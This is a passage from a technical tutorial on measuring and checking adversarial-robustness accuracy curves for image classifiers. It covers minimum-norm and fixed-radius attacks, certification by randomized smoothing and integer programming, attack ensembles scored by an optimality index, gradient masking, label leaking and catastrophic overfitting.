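Binary search looks for the smallest radius at which a fixed-radius attack succeeds on a particular input. Suppose the plot has 31 radii, from 1/255 to 31/255, and an image has a minimum distance of 5/255. The search tries the middle radius, 16/255, and the attack succeeds. It then tries 8/255 (success), 4/255 (failure), 6/255 (success) and 5/255 (success). This takes five runs instead of 31 and determines the image's status at every radius on the grid.

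The method assumes that an attack that succeeds at one radius also succeeds at every larger one. This is true of an ideal attack on the ball, but it can be false for real attacks. The fast gradient sign method always moves each pixel by the full ε, so it may miss a thin region of error that a smaller ε would have hit. For this attack, Dong and colleagues run a line search before the binary search.

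If the attack fails at 16/255 on the image above, the search moves upwards and may return 20/255. This is still a valid upper bound on the image's distance, provided the attack succeeded at 20/255, but it is a loose one. Binary search is therefore a good way to compute a whole curve with a strong fixed-radius attack.

### Minimum-norm attacks

A minimum-norm attack treats the size of the perturbation as the thing to minimise. The Carlini–Wagner attack, for instance, looks for the x′ that minimises

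‖x′ − x‖² + c × max(score of the true class − highest other score, 0).

The first term keeps x′ close to x, and the second adds a penalty as long as the classifier labels x′ correctly. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms and is chosen by binary search.

FAB uses the geometry of the decision boundary instead. At each step it does the following:

1. It approximates the boundary between the true class and each other class by a flat hyperplane, using the scores and their gradients at the current point, and picks the nearest one.
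2. It projects both the current point and the original input onto that hyperplane, within the pixel limits, and moves to a weighted average of the two projections, or slightly beyond it.
3. If the classifier is wrong at the new point, it records the distance if it is the smallest so far, then moves a tenth of the way back towards the original input.

At the end, FAB uses three more evaluations to shorten the best perturbation along the line to the original input. FAB differs from DeepFool, an earlier attack that moves towards the boundary and stops as soon as it has crossed, by projecting the original input in step 2. Croce and Hein show that, on an adversarially trained MNIST network, using this projection to draw the search towards the original input lowers the measured curve, and the backward move in step 3 lowers it further.

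One run gives a distance for each input, and these distances give the accuracy at every radius. The table compares the computation needed for the 31-radius plot, assuming that projected gradient descent takes 100 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, and FAB takes 100 steps from a single starting point.

| Procedure | Runs per image | Passes per image | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
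| Grid | up to 31 | up to 6,200 | broken or not at each radius |
| Binary search | 5 | 1,000 | smallest radius on the grid that breaks the image |
| FAB | 1 | 303 | a distance that can fall between grid points |

The pass counts in the rows are not directly comparable, because a fixed-radius attack can use its whole run on one radius, which can make it stronger there. Random restarts multiply the number of passes in any of the three rows. For a whole curve, a minimum-norm attack is usually the natural choice, with a strong fixed-radius attack as a check at the radii that matter most.

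### Ten inputs

Suppose a minimum-norm attack returns these distances for ten inputs, in units of 1/255:

0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8.

The two zeros are inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any change, so accuracy is 0.8 at ε = 0. An input counts as broken once ε reaches its distance. At ε = 2 five inputs are broken and accuracy is 0.5. It is 0.3 at ε = 4 and 0 at ε = 8. The curve drops in steps of 0.1 per input, so it drops by 0.2 at ε = 2, where two inputs break at once.

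Now run a second attack on the same inputs. It finds a perturbation of 3 for the ninth input, where the first attack needed 6. On the seventh it does worse, returning 5 instead of 4. The rest are the same. The best estimate uses the smaller distance for each input:

| ε (in 1/255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
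| Second attack | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Smaller distance for each input | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

One smaller distance lowers the first attack's curve by 0.1 for 3 ≤ ε < 6. At ε = 4, each attack alone gives an accuracy of 0.3, but together they give 0.2 because they fail on different inputs. Taking the lower of the two curves at that radius would still give 0.3. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend combining attacks input by input, although they add that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result.

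### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Attacks bound the true curve from above and certification bounds it from below, as they do at a single radius. If an attack breaks an input x with a perturbation of norm d, then r(x) ≤ d, so attacks never underestimate r(x). Adding attacks, steps or restarts can only lower the measured curve. Croce and Hein found that the attacks of the time sometimes drastically overestimated the minimum distance.

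Certification proves that no perturbation of norm up to some c breaks the input, so r(x) > c. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of inputs with such a proof for c = ε. Suppose a method certifies four of the ten inputs above at ε = 2, where the attacks break five. One input remains undecided, so the true accuracy is 0.4 or 0.5.

#### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier with a smoothed version of it. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, if the original classifier gives the winning class with probability p > 1/2, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

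R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. With p = 0.99, it is about 1.16.

To draw the curve, one estimates a lower limit for p on each test image, computes R from it, and plots the share of images classified correctly with R above ε. A single round of sampling covers all radii. Because p is estimated from a finite sample, the guarantee is statistical and the curve can extend only so far. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p is at least about 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence. For σ = 0.5, R is then about 1.9, so the certified curve drops to zero there even if the classifier is robust at much larger radii.

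More noise extends the curve but tends to lower its left end. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) prove in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* that above a certain noise level, training with noise can rule out some labellings of the training data that the network could otherwise fit. They give this as one reason accuracy on clean images falls. Some plots join the best parts of the curves for several values of σ, but each σ gives a different smoothed classifier, so the joined curve may not belong to any of them. An attack on the original network does not give an upper bound for the smoothed one, so both bounds must come from the same classifier.

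#### Complete verification

Complete verification settles the question exactly if the computation finishes. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) writes the network and the allowed perturbations as a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU unit with input z and output y = max(0, z), where z is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, becomes

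y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

When a = 1, these constraints force y = z, and when a = 0, they force y = 0. A solver then either finds an allowed perturbation that causes an error or proves that none exists. It can also minimise the size of the perturbation, which gives r(x) and therefore the exact curve.

Each unit whose sign can vary within the ball adds a choice between two cases, so 100 such units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Solvers avoid checking most of them, but Croce and Hein still call the computation prohibitive for large networks with ordinary training. If the solver runs out of time on an input, that input counts as uncertified in the lower curve, and as correct in the upper curve unless an attack has caused a misclassification.

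#### The gap between the bounds

The gap between the bounds depends mostly on whether the network was built for certification. For the RobustBench network built that way, the bounds at 8/255 are 0.4 points apart. Croce and colleagues warn that lower bounds for other networks are often far below the true value, so the leaderboard ranks by attacks alone. The leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 network has no certificate, so its proved lower bound is zero, while its upper bound is 73.71%. The true figure is probably much closer to the upper bound, because many strong attacks have failed, but this has not been proved.

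### The attack frontier and the Attack Optimality Index

Without a tight lower bound, one can still compare an attack with the best result from a large pool of attacks. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) took known attacks apart and recombined their components into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They plotted model accuracy under each attack against the budget it used, including computation, and took the lower envelope of all the curves as a reference. They ranked each attack by the area between its curve and the envelope.

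Scionis and colleagues use the smallest distance for each input instead, as in the last row of the ten-input table. They call the resulting curve the attack frontier, and score attacks against it with the Attack Optimality Index (AOI), which comes from an earlier benchmark called AttackBench. Let ρ(0) be the clean accuracy, ε_min the radius at which the frontier reaches zero, A the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε_min, and A* the area under the frontier. Then

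AOI = (ρ(0) × ε_min − A) / (ρ(0) × ε_min − A*).

If an attack breaks nothing new before ε_min, the area under its curve is a rectangle of area ρ(0) × ε_min. The AOI is the area that a given attack removes from this rectangle, divided by the area that the whole pool removes.

In the ten-input example, the rectangle has area 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. Each input adds a tenth of its distance to the area under a curve, so the area is the average distance: 3.1 for the first attack, 2.9 for the second and 2.8 for the frontier. The first attack's AOI is 3.3/3.6 ≈ 0.92, and the second's is 3.5/3.6 ≈ 0.97. Running both attacks and keeping the smaller distance for each input gives an AOI of 1.

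An attack with an AOI of 1 matches the pool but may not have found the true curve, because every attack in the pool could miss the same small perturbation. The pool of Scionis and colleagues contains only white-box attacks that follow gradients, so all of them could miss such perturbations on networks whose gradients are misleading.

### Attack ensembles with a fixed budget

Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues looked for small ensembles that come close to the frontier. Their pool has seven minimum-norm attacks, plus versions that start from random points or target one of the nine most likely wrong classes. Each run may use at most 1,000 queries per image.

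One of the seven, APGD_min, is new. It adapts the projected gradient descent from AutoAttack so that the radius changes during the run:

1. It estimates the distance to the boundary from the local gradient and starts with that radius. If the wrong class is behind by 2 points, for example, and the absolute values of the gradient of that gap add up to 100, the estimated ℓ∞ distance is 2/100 = 0.02, or about 5/255.
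2. It takes a gradient step and projects the result onto the ball of the current radius.
3. If the classifier is now wrong, it shrinks the radius towards the smallest successful perturbation so far. Otherwise, it enlarges the radius.
4. The changes in radius get smaller as the run goes on. At certain checkpoints, the attack halves its step size and restarts from the best adversarial example.

A single run thus homes in on the boundary, where binary search would run the attack several times.

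A greedy algorithm builds the ensemble. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly makes the addition that raises the average AOI most per extra query, until it reaches the query limit. Scionis and colleagues stopped it at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. The larger ensembles contain the smaller ones, so a user can start with 4,000 queries and extend the same run later. For ℓ∞, the 4,000-query ensemble uses 3,200 queries for APGD_min and 800 for the Fast Minimum-Norm attack.

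They chose the ensembles on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. To get a whole AutoAttack curve for comparison, they ran AutoAttack at ten radii for each network and joined the results with straight lines. The table gives the results for the 13 held-out networks at 12,000 queries. The reference radii for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are the customary ones for CIFAR-10, and 3.0 and 4/255 respectively for ImageNet. For ℓ1, they are 12 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNet.

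| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack's mean AOI | 97.8% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| Ensemble's mean AOI | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Networks where the ensemble's AOI is at least as high | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Networks where the ensemble's accuracy at the reference radius is at least as low | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Mean accuracy at the reference radius, ensemble compared with AutoAttack | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

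Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network under ℓ2, where accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. Nearly a quarter of the images that survived AutoAttack were not robust at that radius.

Under ℓ∞ at the reference radius, AutoAttack stays slightly ahead of the ensemble, by 0.2 percentage points on average (two images in a thousand) and by nine images in a thousand at most. Scionis and colleagues note that this test favours AutoAttack, which works at that one radius, while their algorithm chose the ensemble's attacks to do well over the whole curve. Still, the ensemble used 12,000 queries per image and AutoAttack used at most 6,691, so someone who only needs ℓ∞ accuracy at 8/255 has little reason to switch from AutoAttack. For a whole curve on robust networks, the ensemble needs less computation, because AutoAttack has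 to run again at each radius.

The AOI comparison is a little less certain than the comparison at one radius. The straight lines between AutoAttack's ten points can lie above or below the accuracies it would have produced at the radii in between, and several of the ℓ∞ differences are only about a tenth of a percentage point. Scionis and colleagues also use the ensembles to rank classifiers, with a companion score called the Defense Optimality Index.

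### Computing the exact-norm curve

For the exact-norm curve, the attack must search the sphere, which requires a different projection. After each gradient step, the perturbation δ has to end up with a norm of exactly ε:

- In ℓ2, multiply δ by ε/‖δ‖.
- In ℓ∞, cut every entry to the range from −ε to ε. If no entry reaches either end, push the largest one out to ε or −ε, keeping its sign.
- In ℓ1, if δ is too small, increase the absolute value of every entry by the same amount until they add up to ε. If it is too large, use the ordinary projection onto the ball, which lands on the surface.

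The search should start from a random point on the sphere, because the unaltered input isn't on it. As with the ball, an attack can miss errors, so the measured curve is an upper bound on a_exact. A certificate for the ball also covers its surface, so a certified maximum-norm curve is a lower bound for both curves. Under ℓ∞, complete verification can also check the sphere directly. The sphere is then the surface of a cube, with two flat faces for each number in the image (6,144 faces for a CIFAR-10 image), and each face is a box that the solver can handle.

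#### Pixel limits

Clipping pixels to the range from 0 to 1 can bring the perturbation's norm below ε again. For example, adding the perturbation (0.3, 0.4), which has an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, to the two-pixel image (0.9, 0.5) gives (1.2, 0.9). Clipping changes this to (1, 0.9), so the perturbation becomes (0.1, 0.4), with a norm of about 0.41. If the classifier is wrong on the clipped image, the error counts toward the maximum-norm curve at ε = 0.5 but not toward the exact-norm curve at that radius.

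One remedy is to hold the clipped pixel at its limit and enlarge the rest. Here the second entry must grow to √(0.25 − 0.01), or about 0.49, which is still within the limits. With more pixels, enlarging the rest may push others to their limits, and the attack then has to repeat the correction. If every pixel reaches its limit before the norm reaches ε, the perturbation has to change direction.

Rounding to 8-bit values causes a similar problem. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is 127.5 in 8-bit steps, and its square is 16,256.25. The squared norm of any whole-number perturbation is a whole number, so no two 8-bit images are exactly 0.5 apart. An exact-norm evaluation therefore has to allow real-valued pixels or accept norms within a small tolerance of ε.

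At very large radii the sphere may contain no valid image, in which case the input counts as correct (see the previous section). In ℓ2, this happens when ε exceeds the distance from the input to the farthest valid image, which is found by moving every pixel value to the farther end of its range. For a CIFAR-10 image, that distance is between about 27.7 (uniform mid-grey) and 55.4 (every value at its minimum or maximum).

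Kim and Malde instead leave such inputs out of the average when computing their own measure, genuine adversarial accuracy. The two conventions can give very different curves at large radii, so a plot that extends that far should be labeled with the convention used and the number of inputs it affects.

#### A separate run for every radius

Minimum distances do not determine the exact-norm curve. The classifiers f2 and f3 from the previous section have the same minimum distance for each input but different exact-norm curves. An input's minimum distance, if correct, shows only that the input passes the exact-norm test at every radius below that distance.

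Binary search doesn't work for the exact-norm curve, because an attack's success at one radius doesn't guarantee success at the next. An input that fails at 3/255 must still be tested at 4/255. With 31 radii and 200 passes per attack, the full curve takes 6,200 passes per image.

If an attack on the ball has already found a perturbation that works, one can first scale it to norm ε and check whether the classifier is still wrong. This takes only one forward pass per radius, and the evidence on the shape of error regions suggests that the scaled perturbation will often work at ordinary radii. Only the inputs that the classifier still gets right need a full attack on the sphere.

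#### Between grid points

The maximum-norm curve never rises as ε grows, so its values at two radii bound its value at any radius between them. In the ten-input example, if the first attack's distances are the true ones, a_max is 0.5 at ε = 2 and 0.3 at ε = 4. At ε = 3 it must therefore lie between 0.3 and 0.5, and it is 0.4. If the values come from attacks, only the upper bound is certain. An attack result of 0.5 at ε = 2 proves that accuracy at ε = 3 is at most 0.5, but the lower bound requires a certified value at ε = 4.

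On the exact-norm curve, the accuracies at two radii do not bound the accuracies between them. Suppose every input fails at all norms between 2.4 and 2.6 and at no others. Then a_exact is 1 at ε = 2 and at ε = 3, but 0 at ε = 2.5. A finer grid is less likely to miss such a dip, but no finite grid can rule one out. The only general lower bound on a_exact between grid points is a_max at the same radius. Exact-norm results are best plotted as separate points, because a line between them would show accuracies that nobody has measured or bounded.

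## Checking a curve before trusting it

A curve measured with attacks is an upper bound on the true curve and can be far above it. Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guide because other researchers kept breaking defences soon after they were published. Several of the guide's checks need only the plot. They warn that even a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on their list, so passing proves little. Failing a check on the curve's shape does show that the measured curve is not the true one, because no true maximum-norm curve can have that shape.

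### The shape of a maximum-norm curve

At ε = 0 the ball contains only the unaltered input, so the curve must start at clean accuracy. If it starts at 100% for a classifier that misclassifies some unaltered inputs, the evaluators have probably left those inputs out, which raises every later point too. For the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, leaving them out would raise adversarial accuracy at ε = 8/255 from 73.71% to 78.7%.

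From there the curve must never rise, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. If it does rise, the attack has missed perturbations at the larger radius that it found at the smaller one. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) reports a curve that rises. The paper's defence protects CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. It adds noise to each incoming image, uses the model's response to judge whether someone has tampered with the image, and if so corrects the model's internal representation of it. Average accuracy over 12 datasets was 65.4% on clean images and 58.5% at 1/255, then rose to 61.0% at 4/255 and was 59.8% at 16/255.

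Malik and colleagues attribute the dip at 1/255 to weak attacks being hard to tell from clean images, which leaves some of them uncorrected. That may well be right, but an adversary with a budget of 4/255 can also use a weak attack, so adversarial accuracy at 4/255 is at most 58.5%. The curve is also nearly flat because the attacks targeted CLIP without the defence. Malik and colleagues say so, and earlier papers on such defences did the same, but Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an adversary who is unaware of the defence.

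The no-rise check only works on raw results. Counting an input as broken at every radius above the one where it first failed, as the previous section recommended, gives a better estimate but makes a rise impossible, however poor the attack. Curves from minimum-norm attacks can't rise either, because they are built from sorted distances. A correct curve can still have flat stretches. The true curve of the classifier f1 is flat between ε = 1 and ε = 2, so the checklist's requirement that a larger budget "strictly" increase the attack's success is too strong.

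Finally, the curve must fall as ε grows. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier assigns that grey image to one class, so only inputs from that class can still be classified correctly. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, which limits accuracy at ε = 0.5 to 10%, the level of random guessing. At ε = 1 the ball contains every valid image, and accuracy is zero unless the classifier gives the same answer to all of them. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the horizontal axis until accuracy reaches 0%. If accuracy levels off above that, the attack was applied incorrectly.

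High accuracy at somewhat smaller radii is suspicious too. Noise with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, according to Carlini and colleagues, although people can often still read MNIST digits at 0.3. They also report that at least half of MNIST digits have an image of a different digit less than 9 away in ℓ2 distance, so a classifier that labels those neighbours correctly has an adversarial accuracy of at most 50% at ε = 9. The ReACT-CLIP plots stop at 32/255, a quarter of the radius needed to turn any image grey, where accuracy is still stable.

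### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is any property of a classifier that makes the gradient a poor guide for attacks, even though perturbations that fool the classifier still exist.

For example, suppose the four-pixel classifier from the first section, which only sums the pixels, first rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.01. Shifting all four pixels by 0.06 still fools it on every image, so its true accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06 is 0%. But a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient therefore leaves every image unchanged, and the measured curve stays flat at 100%.

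To fix this, the attacker rounds as usual when computing the classifier's answer but computes the gradient as if rounding left the image unchanged. This gives the gradient of the plain sum, and the attack succeeds at once. Carlini and colleagues recommend this trick for any processing step whose output stays close to its input.

Masking can also be partial, so that the curve falls but stays too high. Very large scores can shrink the gradient for only some inputs. A defence that adds random noise gives a different gradient each time, so the attacker has to average over many draws. Carlini and colleagues suggest first holding the randomness fixed. If the attack still fails, it probably needs repair.

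A slowly falling curve looks the same whether the classifier is robust or its gradients are misleading. Telling the two apart requires further attacks.

### Testing the attack

Carlini and colleagues recommend several comparisons, all at the same radius. Any of these results suggests that the main attack is missing errors:

- Doubling the number of steps lowers accuracy further.
- A single-step attack breaks inputs that a many-step attack does not.
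- A black-box attack breaks inputs that a white-box attack does not. The white-box attacker knows more, so this is strong evidence of gradient masking.
- Adversarial examples made for a similar, undefended network fool the defended one where direct attacks fail.
- Random points in the ball include errors that the attack did not find. They suggest trying a few hundred thousand points for each of about a hundred inputs.

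Evaluators have to make these comparisons input by input, as they do when combining attacks. Current black-box attacks do poorly against randomised classifiers.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a more direct test. They plant adversarial examples in a modified copy of the network and check whether the attack finds them. For each test image:

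1. They draw random points well inside the ball of radius ε, and others on its surface.
2. They keep all of the network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate the inner points from the surface points without error.
3. The clean image counts as an inner point, so every surface point is now an adversarial example for it.
4. They run the original attack on the modified network. They also try random points, about as many as the attack's queries, to see how hard the test is.

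An attack passes the test if it finds a planted example for at least 95% of images. The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed the test. One of them found a planted example for only 4% of images because of a bug in how the network was run. Its normalisation layers, which rescale values using statistics of the data, kept updating those statistics during the attack, so the network changed while the attack was running. Fixing the bug and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 brought the test score to 100%, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less.

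One flawed evaluation passed the test. Its attack was sound, but it pushed images away from the class the network predicted instead of the true class. When the network had already misclassified an image, this sometimes corrected the mistake. The test could not catch this flaw because the modified network makes no mistakes on clean images.

The planted examples also lie on the surface of the ball, so an attack that only tries full-size perturbations could pass the test and still miss errors inside the ball.

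### Why an exact-norm curve may rise

The no-rise check does not apply to the exact-norm curve, because spheres of different radii share no points. For example, the exact-norm accuracy of f2 correctly rises from 0 at ε = 5 to 0.5 at ε = 6. An exact-norm curve also does not have to reach zero.

A rise in accuracy can still come from a weak attack. Rescaling helps detect this too. If many of the perturbations that worked at the smaller radius still work when scaled up to the larger one, the attack at the larger radius missed them.

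The exact-norm curve must equal clean accuracy at ε = 0. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, the grey image still sets a limit for many inputs. An image with at least one pixel value of exactly 0 or 1 is exactly 0.5 from uniform grey, so the grey image lies on the sphere of that radius around the image. This applies to any MNIST digit with a pure black background.

Measuring both curves gives a further check, since a_exact(ε) cannot be below a_max(ε). If the measured exact-norm accuracy is lower than the measured maximum-norm accuracy, the attack on the ball has missed errors on its surface.

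### One point at full radius

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) blurs the two constraints. It computes a single perturbed image,

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇J(x, y)),

where J is the training loss and y the true class. Papers usually describe the threat model as a ball, "norm at most ε". But x′ is a single point at essentially full radius: a corner of the ℓ∞ cube, unless some gradients are exactly zero or some pixels run into their limits.

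If we ignore pixel limits, accuracy under FGSM is at least a_exact(ε), which is at least a_max(ε). FGSM accuracy need not equal either, and it can rise as ε increases, as an exact-norm curve can.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) measures accuracy under attack on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The attacks include FGSM, a variant that takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and a version of that variant that takes many small steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ε in 8-bit pixel levels.

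| Training | Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | one step, least likely class | 78.4 | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| Ordinary | many steps, least likely class | 78.3 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| On one-step examples | one step, least likely class | 77.6 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| On one-step examples | many steps, least likely class | 77.4 | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
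| On FGSM examples | FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |

Both many-step curves fall steadily, while all three single-step curves rise somewhere, even the one for the network with ordinary training. The third and fourth rows show how misleading a single-step curve can be. The network appears to lose almost no accuracy between ε = 2 and ε = 16 under the single-step attack, but the many-step attack leaves it with almost none at ε = 16.

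Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε, so they drew a new ε at random for each training image. Carlini and colleagues accept FGSM only alongside other attacks, because its inventors did not intend it as a strong test.

### Label leaking

In the last row of the table, accuracy under attack is up to 12 percentage points higher than clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true class to compute a simple, predictable perturbation. They believe that a network trained on such images learns to recognise the perturbation and read the true class from it. The effect disappeared when they used attacks that did not need the true class or that took many steps.

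*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) casts some doubt on this explanation, because it reports the same effect without giving the attack the true class. It argues that training on single-step examples naturally produces networks for which a small step in the attack direction lowers the loss. The effect may also arise when an attack uses the predicted class, because the attack then pushes misclassified images away from a wrong answer, as in the flawed evaluation that Zimmermann and colleagues describe.

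Label leaking can occur without pushing accuracy above the clean level. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an earlier MNIST network trained on FGSM examples and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed them because ordinary adversarial errors were far more numerous.

Malik and colleagues found a related problem in defences that correct CLIP's representation of an image. An attack pushes the representation away from the true class, and the defence reverses the push. If CLIP had already misclassified the image, the reversal can move the representation into the true class. They attacked every image in their 12 datasets, including the roughly one third that CLIP already misclassified, and tested two earlier defences at stronger settings than the published ones. Accuracy under attack reached 73.5% at 1/255 and 85.3% at 16/255, although CLIP's clean accuracy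 is 66.5%. When they applied one of the defences to the same misclassified images without an attack, it corrected almost none of them.

At that defence's published settings, the inflation was smaller, at most 4.5 percentage points. An error of that size would not show up in the shape of the curve.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with a many-step attack is slow, so researchers have often tried to train with FGSM instead. In many of these attempts, accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD) suddenly fell to zero within a few passes through the training data, while accuracy under FGSM went up. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this catastrophic overfitting. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with different starting points and step sizes, and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and ten random restarts:

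| Starting point in training | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unaltered image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| A random point in the ball | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| A random point in the ball | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| A random point in the ball | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

A step of 16/255 takes any pixel in the ball to the edge of its range or beyond, and clipping then leaves it exactly 8/255 from its original value. In the first and last rows, the network therefore trains almost entirely on corners of the cube. With a random start and a step of 8/255, about half the pixels end up inside their range rather than at its edge. When Wong and colleagues attacked an overfitted network with PGD, the successful perturbations tended to have pixel values inside the range too. They conclude that training examples need to cover the whole ball.

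The perturbation's ℓ∞ norm does not distinguish the rows. Even in the two successful runs, at least one of the 3,072 numbers nearly always reaches the edge, so the norm is still 8/255.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, took images that the network classified correctly both without a perturbation and after the full FGSM step, and tested 100 shorter steps in the same direction. They define "distortion" as the share of these images that the network misclassified at one or more of the shorter steps. During training with FGSM and random starts, distortion appeared at epoch 22 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), just as accuracy under PGD collapsed. Distortion disappeared and accuracy recovered around epoch 45, but both problems returned after epoch 72 and persisted. Two networks trained with many-step attacks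 had no distortion at any time.

On CIFAR-10, the final FGSM-trained networks had an accuracy of 84.5% on clean images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.1% under PGD with 50 steps. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the figures were 26.2%, 49.0% and 0.0%. When Kim, Lee and Lee attacked only the CIFAR-10 images that the network already classified correctly, accuracy under FGSM was 84.4%. The excess over clean accuracy had come from misclassified images that the network classified correctly after the attack.

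A full FGSM curve would have revealed the problem here. The direction of the FGSM step does not depend on ε, so shortening the step gives exactly the image that FGSM produces at a smaller radius. The curve for such a network should dip and then recover as ε approaches 8/255, but a single measurement at 8/255 would miss the dip. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found the same pattern in another network, where small perturbations along the FGSM direction worked better than large ones after the collapse.

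FGSM tries only one point on the sphere, and other points at the same distance may well fool the network. These networks are therefore not necessarily the missing example of a gap between a_exact and a_max.

The cause of the collapse is still under study. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links it to the network losing features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that controls a network's output. *SORA* (2026) lists random starts, regularisation and step sizes that adapt during training as remedies. Kim, Lee and Lee train on the shortest step that causes an error, which raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 0.1% to about 34%. The main precaution when checking a curve is to use a different attack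 from the one used in training.

### What to state beside a curve

Readers can only repeat these checks if the evaluators describe what they did. Anyone who publishes an accuracy curve should give the following:

- The norm, and the pixel scale on which ε is measured.
- The constraint, at most ε or exactly ε. An exact-norm curve also needs the tolerance on the norm and the rule for inputs whose sphere contains no valid image.
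- The pixel limits, and whether the perturbed images are rounded to 8-bit values.
- The attack and its budget: the loss, number of steps, step size, restarts and queries, and how the attack takes any defence into account. It should also be clear whether inputs broken at one radius count as broken at all larger ones.
- The number of inputs and how they were chosen. At an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 2.8 percentage points for 1,000 random inputs and 0.9 for 10,000.
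- The treatment of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any change.

Evaluators differ most on the last item, how to treat inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. Some leave these inputs out, and others attack them along with the rest, which is unnecessary and allows label leaking. Malik and colleagues pass them through the defence unperturbed. But they select these images using the undefended network's answers, so they never attack an image that only the defended network gets right. The defended classifier's answers on clean images should determine which inputs count as errors from the start.

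A short caption can cover all six points: "The curve shows accuracy on the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images under ℓ∞ changes of at most ε, with pixels kept between 0 and 1 and not rounded. The attack is PGD on cross-entropy through the full classifier, with 200 steps of size ε/10 and ten random restarts, run separately at each radius. Images misclassified before any change count as errors at every radius."

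## Comparing classifiers by their curves

### One curve above another

Two classifiers are simplest to compare when their maximum-norm curves never cross. If A's true curve lies above B's at every radius, A classifies more inputs correctly against an adversary with any budget in that norm, so the comparison doesn't require choosing a radius.

Measured curves support a weaker conclusion, because an attack gives only an upper bound on true adversarial accuracy. If attacks leave A with 60% accuracy and B with 50%, A's true accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 60% and B's anywhere from 0% to 50%, so A might still be weaker. Proving that A is better requires a certified lower bound for A that is higher than B's accuracy under attack. RobustBench has such a pair at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, where the network built for certification has a proved accuracy of 32.24% and the network with ordinary training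 scores 0.0% under AutoAttack. The leaderboard's top network has no certificate, so it cannot be proved better than the certified one in this way.

Without certificates, the comparison assumes that the attacks work about equally well on both classifiers. Small leads often depend on the attack. For example, Scionis and colleagues label two of their CIFAR-10 networks C4 and C5. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, AutoAttack puts C4 ahead, with 70.9% accuracy to C5's 70.3%, but their 12,000-query ensemble puts C5 ahead, 70.4% to 70.1%.

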